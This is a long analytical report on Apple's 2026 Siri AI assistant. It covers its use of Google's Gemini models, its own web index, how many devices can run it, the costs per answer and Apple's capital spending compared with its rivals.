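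Apple licensed the hardest part of both products from other companies, which worked well for music and badly for maps. Apple Music launched with the same songs as Spotify, while Apple's licensed map data was much worse than Google's. By licensing Google's Gemini models, Apple has avoided the mistake of starting with poor technology, but it has also gone back to depending on Google, after spending billions of dollars to end that dependence in maps.

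We can't estimate how often Apple succeeds from these three examples. People remember Maps for its disastrous launch, Apple Music for its size and Ping for its failure, and they tend to forget entries that faded away. Apple closed its Newsstand app for magazines in 2015 and its mobile advertising network, iAd, in 2016, and neither comes up much in arguments about search. Even if someone had picked the three examples at random and counted Maps and Music as successes, the 95% confidence interval for Apple's success rate would run from about 9% to 99%. A useful estimate would need a full list of the markets Apple has entered and a definition of success chosen before anyone looked up the results.

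## What has Apple's Siri AI achieved so far?

Apple released Siri AI as a beta on 14 September 2026. It can answer general questions from the web, apparently using Apple's own index, and people open it with the same button as the old Siri. But only a minority of iPhones can run it, and Apple hasn't said how many people use it. The only usage figure Apple has given covers all of Siri and dates from before the release.

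### Two years late

In June 2024, Apple first showed a Siri that could draw on people's messages and emails, but it later postponed the release. Mike Rockwell, who leads Siri, said Apple had rebuilt the assistant "from the ground up" (Christoffel, *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, 2026).

Apple's plan for web search became public in September 2025, when Bloomberg's *Apple Planning AI Web Search Tool for Siri to Rival OpenAI* (2025) described a system called World Knowledge Answers, which some Apple executives called an "answer engine". Apple planned to add it to Siri in spring 2026 and had discussed adding it to Safari and Spotlight later. The system would find information across the internet and summarise it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence & Siri Revamp In 2026* (2025), so it would have been a full AI search service.

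MediaPost's *Apple Launching AI-Based 'Answer Engine'* reports that Apple formally agreed with Google that same week to test one of Google's models for Siri. The test presumably went reasonably well, because in January 2026 the two companies announced their multi-year deal to build on Gemini.

Apple did not release Siri AI in the spring. It presented the software on 8 June at its annual developer conference, with a live demonstration. Near Media's *Siri AI, Z-Click 68%, Gemini + GBP, AI Liability, Siri Search* describes the live demonstration as unusual for Apple and attributes it to the company's record, because most of its earlier promises about Siri and AI had been "vaporware". Developers could try the software that day, and a public test version followed in July.

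The September release was for people aged 13 and over. According to Rijo (2026), in *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%*, Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, said that it began with US English and added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish in October. By mid-October, Apple's material for a new Apple TV listed English-language Siri AI in eight markets, including Britain, India and Australia.

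### How Siri AI handles a request

Suppose that someone asks, "Will it rain when I land on Friday?" Siri AI has to find the flight in the person's email and then look up a forecast. Apple's executives explained the system to reporters in June, and 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* quotes them at length. A request like this would go through roughly these steps:

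1. Models on the phone turn the speech into text. They can also work out what is on the screen, in case the question refers to it.
2. A program called the System Orchestrator decides what the request needs. It can search the Spotlight Semantic Index, which covers the personal content on the device, and it can use actions inside apps, such as adding a recipe to Notes.
3. If the request is simple, a model on the phone deals with it. The orchestrator sends harder ones to larger models on servers, through a system called Private Cloud Compute. Apple says that nobody, including Apple, can see or store these requests.
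4. If the answer depends on current events or other facts about the world, Siri AI looks them up in what Apple calls its World Knowledge Service, and the model bases its answer on what it finds.

The World Knowledge Service appears to be the finished form of the "answer engine" that Bloomberg described.

Apple's control of the operating system matters most in the second step, because rival chatbots can't search the phone's index of personal content. But the index mostly helps with questions that nobody would have typed into Google. MacRumors' guide to the new Siri gives typical examples, such as "What's the door code Sarah texted me?" In the flight example, only the weather forecast could have replaced a Google search.

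Ternus described Siri AI as "primarily request-based today", meaning it acts when someone asks it to. Apple hopes to build on the orchestrator so that the assistant can do more across apps.

### Google's part in the models

Apple uses five main models, which it calls Apple Foundation Models (AFM):

| Model | Where it runs | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| AFM Core | On the device | Everyday requests |
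| AFM Core Advanced | On the newest devices with enough memory | More natural voices, better dictation |
| AFM Cloud | Apple's servers | Requests that need a larger model, at low cost and with little delay |
| AFM Cloud Image | Apple's servers | Making and editing pictures |
| AFM Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning and tasks with several steps |

It isn't obvious how much of the new Siri is Google's work. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, describes it as running on a custom Gemini model. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said Apple uses neither the models Google provides to its customers nor any code from the Gemini app. Both statements can be true, because a version of Gemini made specially for Apple wouldn't be one that Google provides to its customers.

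Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said Apple trained the first four models on its own data, then refined them using the outputs of Google's best Gemini models. This technique, called distillation, lets a smaller model learn to imitate a stronger one. MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes a MacRumors article that also concludes that Apple learned from Gemini and didn't simply adopt it.

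The exception is AFM Cloud Pro, which Subramanya said was similar in quality to the best Gemini models. The published remarks don't cover how Apple made it, and it could well be a modified Gemini. It also needs Google's computers, where Apple had the Nvidia chips set up so they couldn't expose the contents of its servers. Google has called itself Apple's "preferred cloud provider", according to Wccftech's *Google Creates A Privacy Conundrum*. In November, neither Ternus nor Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, said how much of Siri AI's work Google's infrastructure handles.

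Apple therefore depends on Google less than the phrase "Siri runs on Gemini" suggests, but more than Federighi's denials suggest. If the deal ended, Apple could presumably keep using the four smaller models, unless the contract forbids it. But they would gradually fall behind without newer Gemini models to learn from, and Apple would need somewhere else to run the model that handles the hardest requests.

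### Whose web index supplies the answers?

Federighi told reporters that Apple doesn't use Google Search "or anything like that" as the foundation for Siri AI's knowledge, and that Apple had built the World Knowledge Service over many years. Apple's documents support this, suggesting that most answers come from an index Apple built, though they don't explicitly say it is the only source.

Apple has had a web crawler, Applebot, for more than a decade. When Apple confirmed this in 2015, AppleInsider noted that people had assumed Siri and Spotlight sent their web searches to a search engine such as Google or Bing. Apple says in its current instructions for website owners that pages collected by Applebot appear in searches in Siri, Spotlight and Safari. Siri can also draw facts from these pages to answer "broad world knowledge questions". Apple ranks the pages much as an ordinary search engine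 does, by their relevance, the links to them, the user's location, the page's design and how people have responded to earlier results.

Apple's *Search & Privacy* policy, dated 26 October 2026, states that Siri may send all or part of a request to Apple when it needs information from the web. The policy names no outside index. It allows Apple to send a random sample of queries to unnamed "search tools", but only to evaluate and improve Apple's own results. It also lets outside companies process search information for Apple, so another index could still be involved.

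Apple's index is probably much smaller than Google's. In August 2024, Search Engine Roundtable reported on a document that put Apple's index at billions of websites, which probably means billions of pages, since few people would count that many separate websites. Google's index, with hundreds of billions of sources, may have been around a hundred times as large. The difference would matter little for a question about the next solar eclipse but could matter a lot for one about an obscure product or a small town's bus timetable.

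Apple can improve its results by using people's searches in Siri and Spotlight to tune its search models. It also receives the queries people type into Safari, unless they turn this off, even though Google normally provides the results page. Apple's policy mentions which of its own suggestions people select, but not which of Google's results they click. Apple can therefore learn what iPhone owners want to know, but much less about which pages satisfy them. Google's ranking depends heavily on knowing which pages satisfy people.

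Publishers can use a tag called "nosnippet" to stop Siri AI from drawing on their pages while keeping those pages in Apple's search results. Siri AI also leaves out pages that publishers have marked as paywalled, which could make its answers about the news worse.

Apple owns the index and gets help with the models, which is roughly the reverse of what Microsoft did with MSN Search, which had a huge audience in 2000 but rented its search technology. This approach also let Apple enter AI search without building the public results page that a general search engine needs. Near Media concludes that Siri AI "is Apple Search effectively".

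### A button, a swipe and an app

An iPhone owner can start Siri AI by pressing the side button, saying "Hey Siri", or swiping down from the Dynamic Island, the black area at the top of newer iPhone screens. On iPads and Macs, Apple (2026) has also built it into Spotlight, so people can ask questions in the same box they use to find files. Siri AI also works through Apple Watches, AirPods and car screens, and the iPhone's camera has a Siri mode for asking about whatever is in view.

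Siri also has a separate app, which saves past conversations and syncs them across a person's Apple devices. Fortune (2026) noted in June that this puts Siri in more direct competition with ChatGPT. The saved conversations could give people a reason to return to Siri.

Siri AI has many access points, but this list doesn't include the most important one, Safari's address bar, which still normally sends searches to Google. Bloomberg's report suggests that Apple had considered putting its answer engine there too.

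People can also switch from Siri to ChatGPT within the Siri app. In the June test version, they held a finger on the text field, tapped "Ask…" and chose ChatGPT, as Mendes explains in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (2026). Siri is the default, and this shortcut is easy to miss. Anyone who likes ChatGPT enough to look for the shortcut would probably find it quicker to open ChatGPT's own app.

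Apple collects the number of requests people send to ChatGPT through its ChatGPT extension and the approximate size of the replies, according to its *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*. A fall in the share of requests passed to ChatGPT would be useful evidence that people trust Siri's own answers more, although it wouldn't account for people who go straight to the ChatGPT app.

### Most iPhones can't run it

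Siri AI reaches only part of Apple's installed base, because it needs a fairly recent device. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* lists 33 iPhone models that can run iOS 27, going back to the iPhone 11 of 2019. Only 14 of them can run Siri AI: the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and every model from the iPhone 16 onwards. The ordinary iPhone 15, released in the same month as the Pro, can run iOS 27 but not Siri AI. Siri AI also runs on any Mac or iPad with an M1 chip or later, and on a few other Apple devices.

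Many more people can't use Siri AI because of where they live. It isn't available in China, where Apple is still dealing with regulatory requirements. In the EU, people can use it on Macs and Apple's Vision Pro headset but not on iPhones or iPads, because of a dispute over EU competition law.

Apple's wider set of AI features supports 16 languages, but by November Siri AI supported only six. The device and Siri also have to be set to the same language, according to Apple's support page. The October expansion added languages, but iPhone owners in France, Spain and Portugal still can't use Siri AI, so the main gains were probably in Japan, South Korea, Brazil and Spanish-speaking America.

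Apple won't say what share of its installed base can run the new Siri. When analysts asked in January, Parekh said only that the share was "growing", according to Fortune (2026). Apple also stopped publishing iPhone unit sales in 2018, so the estimate below assumes annual sales close to those of the last few years it did publish. The other percentages are guesses.

| Step | Assumption | iPhones left |
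|---|---|---|
| Sold between September 2023 and September 2026 | 230 million a year | 690 million |
| Able to run Siri AI | 45% of sales in the first year, 85% in the next two | 495 million |
| Still in use | 95% | 470 million |
| Outside the EU and China | 75% | 350 million |
| Set to a supported language | 85% | 300 million |

If there are about 1.5 billion iPhone users, roughly 31% have a phone that can run Siri AI, but only 20% can use it. If the sales figure and the share outside the EU and China are each off by a fifth in the same direction, the number of iPhone users with access could be anywhere from about 190 million to 430 million. Macs and iPads would add more devices, though many belong to people who already have an eligible iPhone.

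The earlier estimate of how many queries an update could bring assumed a billion eligible devices and came to 300 million queries a day. If 300 million devices are eligible instead, and the same share of people try Siri AI, keep using it and use it as often, the estimate falls to 90 million queries a day. That is less than 1% of Google's volume, too little for most outside measurements to detect.

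This weakens the first premise of the argument for a fast entry, that the owner of an operating system can reach all of its devices with a software update. Apple nearly did that with Maps in 2012, but Siri AI needs hardware that old phones lack, so Apple has to wait for people to buy new ones. If sales continue at a similar rate, most iPhones in use should be able to run Siri AI by September 2029, when the three years end. But many of their owners would have had it for only a year or two by then, and the exclusions in the EU and China could still apply.

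### What early testers thought

Apple's Federighi described Siri AI as an "integral but conversational tool" that people use in the moment, not a separate chatbot, Spoonauer reports in *Apple insists new Siri AI isn't a chatbot* (2026). Apple doesn't present it as a replacement for ChatGPT, a position Tom's Guide summarizes in the title *Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT*. Apple may be lowering expectations, but the design fits Federighi's description, since much of the new software deals with personal content and actions inside apps.

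The first reactions were moderately positive. Axios titled its article *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026). In July, after the public test version came out, Smith's *iOS 27 preview* (2026) called Siri AI "practical but plain". Near Media saw nothing in Apple's announcement that Google hadn't already done with AI. All of these judgements came before the September release, so they reflect opinions of the idea and the test versions, not how well the released beta answers questions.

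In November, Ternus told analysts that Apple was "very pleased with the reviews and feedback", though one would expect a chief executive to praise a new product.

The new Siri is practical but plain. It might still please iPhone owners who remember the old version and expect little, but it gives ChatGPT users few reasons to switch.

Testers could compare answer quality by putting the same few hundred questions to Siri AI, ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, and having people grade the replies without knowing which service produced them. The questions should include recent events and obscure subjects, where a smaller index would harm the answers most. Testers should also record which questions Siri AI declines to answer or passes on, since a service can look accurate by avoiding difficult questions.

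Apple also limits each person's daily use of Siri AI and plans to let people pay for more. The limit may hardly affect someone who asks two questions a day, but it could annoy those who ask dozens, who are already the hardest users to keep.

### What the 2.5 billion requests show

On 2 November, Ternus told analysts that Siri receives more than 2.5 billion requests a day, including timers and other commands. This figure is separate from Apple's count of 2.5 billion devices. It can't be a result of Siri AI, because Lilian Rincon, a vice president for AI products at Apple, had announced the same figure on 9 September, five days before Siri AI's release. *Apple Says Users Make 2.5 Billion Siri Requests Daily* (Schwartz, 2026) reported her announcement on 10 September.

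Press reports in June gave an older figure of 1.5 billion. Siri had reached the higher figure before the public release of Siri AI, so the new assistant can't explain much of what looks like fast growth. The two figures may also count different things, for instance if one includes only spoken requests and the other also includes typed ones.

The repeated figure also doesn't prove that Siri AI had no effect in its first seven weeks. An extra 90 million questions a day, as estimated above, would have raised the total from 2.5 billion to only 2.59 billion, which Apple could still have called "more than 2.5 billion". Apple did not say how many people use Siri AI, what share of devices run it, or how often people use the features that need its servers.

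Outside figures are hard to interpret as well. StatCounter's data cover only visits to websites, so they don't count a person who reads an answer in Siri and taps nothing. Apple's page for website owners mentions that Siri's answers may include links to sources, but Search Engine Journal found no other mention of such links in Apple's announcement. If people rarely follow these links, website traffic data will greatly understate use of Siri AI.

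It's hard to judge Siri AI's effect on Google searches from Google's own growth either. In October, Google's chief executive reported rapid growth in queries, but for the quarter that ended on 30 September, about two weeks after Siri AI's release. The figure was also worldwide, so faster growth on Android phones could easily hide a small loss on iPhones. In surveys, people who say they use Siri may not know whether they have the new version or the old one.

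Apple's eligibility rules allow a better test. The iPhone 15 and 15 Pro went on sale together, and both run iOS 27, but only the Pro has Siri AI. A research company with a panel of American iPhone owners could compare how each group's use of Google and ChatGPT changed after 14 September. If Siri AI is taking queries from Google and ChatGPT, use of those services should fall more, or grow less, among Pro owners. People who buy the Pro tend to spend more on phones and may use AI more, so the company would have to compare changes in use and not just levels. Google and OpenAI could probably make the same comparison with records from their iPhone apps.

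Even a good panel would have had less than 12 weeks of data by early December, and only about two months for the languages added in October. Bing's share took about four weeks to settle in Allcott and colleagues' two-day group. People using a new assistant out of curiosity might take longer, and others will get Siri AI only when they get a new iPhone over the holidays. The panel would need to follow both groups well into 2027 to see whether any early change lasted.

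## How much capital does the device route save?

Apple's capital expenditure was about $9 billion in fiscal 2026, while Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. Most of that gap has little to do with search. Apple pays for AI mainly through research, licences and rented servers. It could also afford its own search engine, since Google estimated in 2020 that the equipment would cost Apple about $20 billion.

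### Apple's spending and its rivals' plans

Apple's capital expenditure fell in the year it released Siri AI. It was $9.04 billion in the fiscal year that ended on 26 September 2026, down from $12.72 billion the year before, according to *Apple, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a reading of Apple's annual report. Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to American regulators, shows that it spent $6.8 billion in the first nine months, which leaves only $2.2 billion for the quarter in which Siri AI came out. Apple spent between $9.4 billion and $12.7 billion in each of the five previous years, according to filings reproduced by edgar.tools, so its 2026 total was the lowest in at least six years.

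The plans of the other four companies come from Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, published in October 2026.

| Company | Capital expenditure | Period | What it pays for besides consumer search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | $9.0 billion | Year to September 2026, actual | Offices, shops, manufacturing equipment |
| Amazon | About $220 billion | 2026, planned | Servers for cloud customers, warehouses |
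| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion | 2026, planned | Servers for cloud customers, YouTube, training Gemini |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion | 2026, planned | Servers for cloud customers, business software |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion | 2026, planned | Social networks, advertising systems, model training |

On these figures, the four companies would spend about $82 for every $1 Apple spent. The comparison is a little unfair because it compares planned spending with actual spending, and because some of the four count certain leases, while Apple's figure covers only cash paid for property, plant and equipment. Neither problem could explain more than a small part of the gap.

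A bigger problem is that the totals include spending unrelated to consumer search, such as Amazon's warehouses and the servers Microsoft rents to banks. They don't show how much goes to consumer search, but evidence in the Google case gives a rough idea. In late 2020 Google estimated that Apple would have to spend about $20 billion to reproduce all of Google's search equipment. Alphabet plans to spend up to ten times that amount in 2026. The estimate would be higher today because equipment has become more expensive and AI answers need more computing. But even if it had tripled, it would be less than a third of Alphabet's planned spending for the year.

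Lower capital expenditure explains only about a tenth of the recent rise in Apple's free cash flow, which is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure. MacDailyNews' *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the investment site The Motley Fool, credits Apple's restraint with helping to raise free cash flow by 38%. But free cash flow rose by about $37 billion, while capital expenditure fell by less than $4 billion. Most of the rest of the increase came from selling more iPhones and other products at good margins. However, Apple would have had much less cash left if it had spent as much as Alphabet.

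### Renting moves the capital to someone else

A company that rents servers still pays for them in the end. Suppose a cloud company buys $5 billion of servers that last five years and rents them all to Apple. To break even, it must charge Apple at least $1 billion a year for the hardware, plus the cost of electricity, buildings and staff. Apple would have no capital expenditure on the servers, but over five years it would pay more than the $5 billion it avoided spending.

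Renting saves money overall only if the servers would otherwise stand idle for part of the day, or if Apple might stop needing them before they wear out. Both are quite likely with a new assistant. Nobody knows how many people will use Siri AI in 2029, and if Apple built servers for 500 million users and got 100 million, it would have wasted most of the money. Renting leaves much of this risk with Apple's suppliers, although they will charge more for taking it.

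Oracle's spending gives an idea of how much capital companies avoid by renting computing power from it. Oracle spent $28.5 billion on data centres and equipment in the three months to the end of August 2026, more than three times what Apple spent in a year. However, Cape Fear Advisors notes that customers' prepayments supplied $11.4 billion of Oracle's cash that quarter. When computing power is scarce, customers may have to help pay for data centres before they can use them, which makes renting look more like investing.

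### Where Apple's AI costs appear

Several of Apple's other costs and commitments grew sharply in fiscal 2026 while its capital expenditure fell:

| Item | Change over the year | Level at the end of fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed intangible assets | Up $13.5 billion | $29.6 billion |
| Commitments to buy goods and services | Up $11.5 billion | $24.8 billion |
| Research and development | Up $11.2 billion | $45.8 billion for the year |
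| Capital expenditure | Down $3.7 billion | $9.0 billion for the year |

These increases can't be added together because they measure different things. Research spending is a cost Apple has already deducted from its profits. Commitments are payments it has promised to make later. Licensed intangible assets are rights to use other companies' property, such as technology or films, and Apple spreads the cost of those rights over several years. The same contract could count first as a commitment and later as an asset.

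The increase in research spending was larger than Apple's entire capital expenditure. Apple attributes the increase mainly to staff and to "higher infrastructure-related costs, including investments in artificial intelligence", but doesn't publish a separate figure for AI. The infrastructure probably includes rented computers for training and testing models, which would make Apple's AI programme considerably bigger than its capital budget suggests. Rijo reports that Apple expects operating expenses of $20.4–20.8 billion in the last quarter of 2026, up 11–13% on a year earlier, and that its finance chief, Kevan Parekh, attributed the rise to research, "in particular AI".

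Neither Apple nor Google has disclosed what Apple pays for Gemini. The reported price is about $1 billion a year, only about 2% of Apple's research spending. Cape Fear Advisors tried to check this price against Apple's accounts, which list $13.5 billion of new licensed assets. Spread over four or five years, those assets would cost Apple $2.7–3.3 billion a year, roughly three times the reported price. Apple may therefore be paying more than $1 billion a year for Gemini, or it may have licensed other things too, such as programmes for Apple TV.

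The timing hints at a link to the deal. Apple's purchase commitments rose by $19.9 billion in the quarter before the two companies announced it in January 2026, and new licensed assets appeared in the quarter after. But neither company names the other in the relevant filings, and Cape Fear Advisors warns that this is "sequence, not causation". The firm also had to correct its earlier analysis, which had put the cost of the new licences at five times the reported fee. The $1 billion figure is the best available, but it is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

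Apple hasn't said what its own servers or its rented ones cost. Now that people are using Siri AI, Apple charges the server costs to its services business, which also includes iCloud and the App Store. Parekh explained to analysts in November how Apple records the revenue, in remarks quoted in Six Colors' *He admit it!* (2026). When someone buys an iPhone, Apple counts part of the price as revenue gradually over the life of the phone, because the buyer has also paid for Siri, Maps and basic iCloud storage. Apple is now adding Siri AI to this bundle.

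The price of the device includes a certain amount of Siri AI use, and subscribers to iCloud+, Apple's paid storage plan, get a higher daily limit. After Apple has sold a phone, every question its owner sends to a server adds to Apple's costs. At Google, by contrast, advertisers pay for the answers, and each extra search is another chance to sell an advertisement.

### What an answer costs

Model companies usually charge by the token, with one price for the text a model reads and a higher one for the text it writes. The cost of one answer is:

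cost = (tokens read × price per token read) + (tokens written × price per token written)

Suppose a small model costs $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million tokens written. If it reads 4,000 tokens, made up of a question and some web pages, and writes a 300-token answer, the reading costs 0.12 cents and the writing 0.075 cents, or about 0.2 cents together. A larger model might cost $1.25 and $10 per million tokens. If it reads the same text but writes 500 tokens, including reasoning the user never sees, the answer costs 1 cent. These prices are assumptions, since Apple hasn't published what it pays. AI search can cost more than ordinary conversation because the model has to read the web pages before it can answer.

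At these two prices, the annual cost depends mainly on how many requests reach the servers:

| Server requests per day | At 0.2 cents each | At 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| 90 million, the earlier rough estimate for Siri AI's general questions | $66 million | $330 million |
| 500 million | $365 million | $1.8 billion |
| 1.4 billion, about a tenth of Google's searches | $1.0 billion | $5.1 billion |
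| 2.5 billion, as many as all of Siri's requests | $1.8 billion | $9.1 billion |

Apple could easily afford to serve 500 million requests a day. Its services business had costs of $21.8 billion in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, or about $29 billion at an annual rate, so even the higher estimate of $1.8 billion a year would add only about 6%. That would lower the gross margin on services, the share of revenue left after direct costs, from 76% to about 74.5%. The added cost comes to $6 a year for each of the roughly 300 million iPhones that can probably use Siri AI, and Apple could recover it with a tiny price increase.

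Heavy users cost more than the average user. Someone who sends 50 questions a day to the larger model would cost Apple more than $180 a year, which probably explains why Apple has set a daily limit. If Apple sent all of Siri's current requests to the larger model, it would spend as much on answers as it did on all its buildings and equipment in fiscal 2026. Apple avoids most of this cost by having the phone handle simple requests such as timers. The phone's owner has already paid for the chip and pays for the electricity.

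AI answers may not cost much more than ordinary searches. Google spent $8.4 billion running its search engine in 2020, not counting what it paid for default positions, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Google hasn't published how many searches it handled that year, but the number was presumably below the five trillion a year it announced in 2025. If it was between two and five trillion, each search cost about 0.2 to 0.4 cents, including staff. An AI search service pays for retrieval as well as the model, so its cost per question would probably be somewhat higher than Google's, though not many times higher if it used a small model.

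Google earns far more from a search than the 1 cent an answer costs. Its search revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $253 billion a year, or 5 cents per search at five trillion searches a year. The true figure is probably a bit lower, because search volume has grown since 2025 and Google has in the past counted some income from services such as Gmail and Maps as search revenue. Even at 4 cents per search, advertising would comfortably cover the cost of an answer.

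But this average is misleading for Siri AI. Google shows advertisements on only about a fifth of its searches. Those must earn around 25 cents each, while the rest earn nothing directly. If people ask Siri AI about history homework and keep using Google to shop for shoes, Apple will pay to answer questions that bring in no advertising income, and Google will keep the searches that do. If people shop through Siri AI too, Apple will pay for those answers and lose its share of Google's advertising income from the same searches in Safari.

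### The price of a search engine of Apple's own

Evidence from the Google trial includes two estimates of what Apple would have to spend to run a general search engine. Apple's own was $6 billion a year on top of what it already spent on developing search. Google's estimate, from late 2020, had several parts:

- It would cost about $20 billion in capital expenditure to reproduce all of the equipment Google used for search.
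- If Apple could compete with half as much equipment, it would need $10 billion to start and another $4 billion a year for technical infrastructure.
- Engineers and product managers would cost a further $7 billion a year, even if Apple managed with a third of what Google spent on them.

On Google's figures, the half-size version would therefore cost $10 billion to set up and $11 billion a year to run. The running cost is nearly twice Apple's estimate, perhaps because Apple already had a crawler, an index and search staff, and was counting only additional spending. Google based its figures on its own costs, and a newcomer might find cheaper ways to do the same work. But Apple may have underestimated the job, as it did with Maps.

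The estimates leave out much of the cost of making money from search. In 2020, Google spent $11.1 billion on running its search advertising business, more than it spent on the search engine itself. Bing's total search advertising revenue that year was $7.7 billion, less than Google spent on either one. Extra features also add to the cost. According to an internal Google document, showing web and video results on the same page costs about five times as much per query as showing web results alone.

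Both estimates also predate ChatGPT, so they leave out the cost of the language models that an AI search service needs today. Apple might save money elsewhere, because an assistant that gives one answer doesn't need a full results page or, at least initially, a system for selling advertisements. The old estimates are a reasonable guide to the cost of finding and ranking web pages, but not to the total cost of an independent AI search service.

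Apple could have afforded any of these costs in 2026. Reproducing all of Google's search equipment at the 2020 estimate would have used about 15% of Apple's free cash flow. Running the half-size engine would have used 8% a year, and Apple's own $6 billion estimate comes to less than 5%. Apple instead returned $102 billion to shareholders. The $7 billion for engineers and product managers would have been more than 40% of Apple's research budget in 2019, but only 15% of the much larger fiscal 2026 budget.

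Lack of capital is a much more serious obstacle for small companies. John Giannandrea, then at Apple, wrote in an internal document that nobody had built a better search engine because venture capitalists wouldn't fund one, "even though it's a lucrative business". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called search the "biggest no fly zone" for these investors. Apple has the money, and it also has the access to users that Neeva lacked, so it must have other reasons for staying out of general search.

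If Apple earned 5 cents per search, Google's average, it would need about 330 million searches a day to cover $6 billion a year. That is 2.4% of Google's volume, which seems achievable for a company with more than a billion customers. Apple would probably earn less per search, however, because advertisers prefer a large audience and Google has spent decades improving its auctions. Apple would also need to cover the cost of selling the advertisements and replace any income it lost from Google.

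Controlling the operating system saves Apple more on distribution than on capital. In 2021 Google paid other companies more than $26 billion for default positions, about three times what it spent running its search engine in 2020. Apple can put its own service on an iPhone for almost nothing, but it gives up whatever another company would have paid for that position.

### Cheap to rent, or dependent on Google?

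If AI models become interchangeable, as Ioannou expects, Apple's strategy should work very well. Apple could change suppliers whenever a contract ended, and companies that had built too many data centres might rent it their spare capacity cheaply.

Some lenders are already worried about the spending. In October 2026 the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook for Meta from stable to negative, citing "significant uncertainty around capital spending". A few days later, Oracle had to offer yields of 7.1% to 8.7% on $10 billion of new bonds. Investors see a risk of overbuilding, though this isn't evidence that it has happened. Apple, by contrast, issued no new long-term debt in fiscal 2026 and has the top rating from Moody's, eight steps above the one for Oracle's new bonds. It could borrow heavily if it later decided to build its own data centres or to buy other companies' servers after a crash.

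Apple's contracts might keep it from benefiting fully from falling computing prices. Its commitments to buy goods and services are about $5.5–6.7 billion a year until fiscal 2030. Apple doesn't say how much of this is for AI, and some of it is for content and distribution rights. But if Apple has agreed to buy a fixed amount of computing power at today's prices, it will have to keep paying those prices even if the market price falls.

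The outlook is worse for Apple if good models or the computers to run them stay scarce. A simple formula shows how much a supplier such as Google could then charge:

highest price = price of the next-best model + cost of switching + value of the difference in quality

Suppose that Apple could rent the next-best model for $1 billion a year and that switching would cost the equivalent of another $500 million a year. If that model were as good as Google's, Google could charge up to $1.5 billion a year before Apple would be better off switching. If Apple expected the next-best model to be worse and to cost it $5 billion a year in lost iPhone profits, Google could charge up to $6.5 billion. The reported fee of $1 billion suggests that Google can't currently charge that much. But Google may have accepted a low fee for other reasons, such as protecting its position as Safari's default search engine.

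Even $6.5 billion would be less than 5% of Apple's free cash flow, so a higher price is probably less of a danger to Apple than falling behind on quality. Google's Gemini assistant competes with Siri, and Google could give its own products a new model several months before Apple received a similar one. The contract may forbid this, but its terms aren't public. The models Apple trains itself give it some protection, but they too depend on Gemini. Apple would need years to match the best models on its own, however much it spent.

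Apple treats a shortage of computing power as a serious risk. In its June quarterly report, it warns investors that demand for AI infrastructure has led to "constrained supply, extended lead times, and increasing costs". Apple says it relies on outside cloud companies and might be unable to get enough capacity on reasonable terms, which could delay new features or limit how many people can use them. Companies list many risks in these reports that never materialise, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this one describes conditions that already exist.

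A shortage can hurt even a buyer as large as Apple. Demand from AI data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips, which Apple buys from other companies. Apple's size and cash let it buy early, but it still raised the prices of many products in June 2026. Even with those increases, it expects its gross margin to fall from 47.9% in the September quarter to 45–46% in the December quarter, mostly because of memory. Six Colors also attributes to memory much of a $33 billion rise in Apple's manufacturing commitments in a single quarter.

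Owning data centres wouldn't have fully solved this problem, since new servers need the same scarce chips. But a company that bought its servers two years ago can keep using them at the old cost, while one that rents must pay the new price when its contract ends. Google also decides how to divide its capacity between its own services and its customers, and in a severe shortage it would have an obvious reason to supply its own services first.

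The price of an answer can fall even while computing power is scarce, because better software and smaller models get more answers out of each server. This will probably make renting cheap over a decade, but shortages are likely to matter more in the three years Apple has to become a search contender. Apple can control its costs during shortages by lowering Siri AI's daily limits or sending more questions to smaller models. But lower limits would affect the heaviest users, and weaker answers would give everyone else another reason to open ChatGPT.

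## How have AI assistants fared with and without built-in distribution?

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, although OpenAI has no operating system of its own. Meta AI and Google's Gemini reached a billion users sooner after launch, helped by phones and apps that people already used, but Google and Meta count monthly rather than weekly users. An estimate that applies the same method to ChatGPT and Gemini still put ChatGPT well ahead in May 2026. Gemini has been closing the gap, and some of its fastest growth came just after Google improved it.

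### A website that people had to look for

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free website. The first phone app came in May 2023, so for nearly six months people had to hear about ChatGPT, find the site and create an account. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year of its release, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

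Some of ChatGPT's advantages had nothing to do with distribution. It was free, and most people had never used anything like it. Unlike Apple's social network Ping, it was useful even to someone whose friends hadn't joined. People could also try it for a few questions without giving up Google.

Graphite, a marketing firm that analyses data from the measurement company Similarweb, estimates that 83% of AI use worldwide now happens in mobile apps. Having to install an app is a serious obstacle for an unknown service, but evidently a small one for a service that people look for by name. More than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, about one in twelve of its weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg.

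People also tend to use ChatGPT more the longer they have had an account. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they had at the start. They had also tried twice as many kinds of task, though that running total can only go up. The sample covers accounts opened since October 2025, while OpenAI was adding features, so part of the increase may come from a better product rather than habit.

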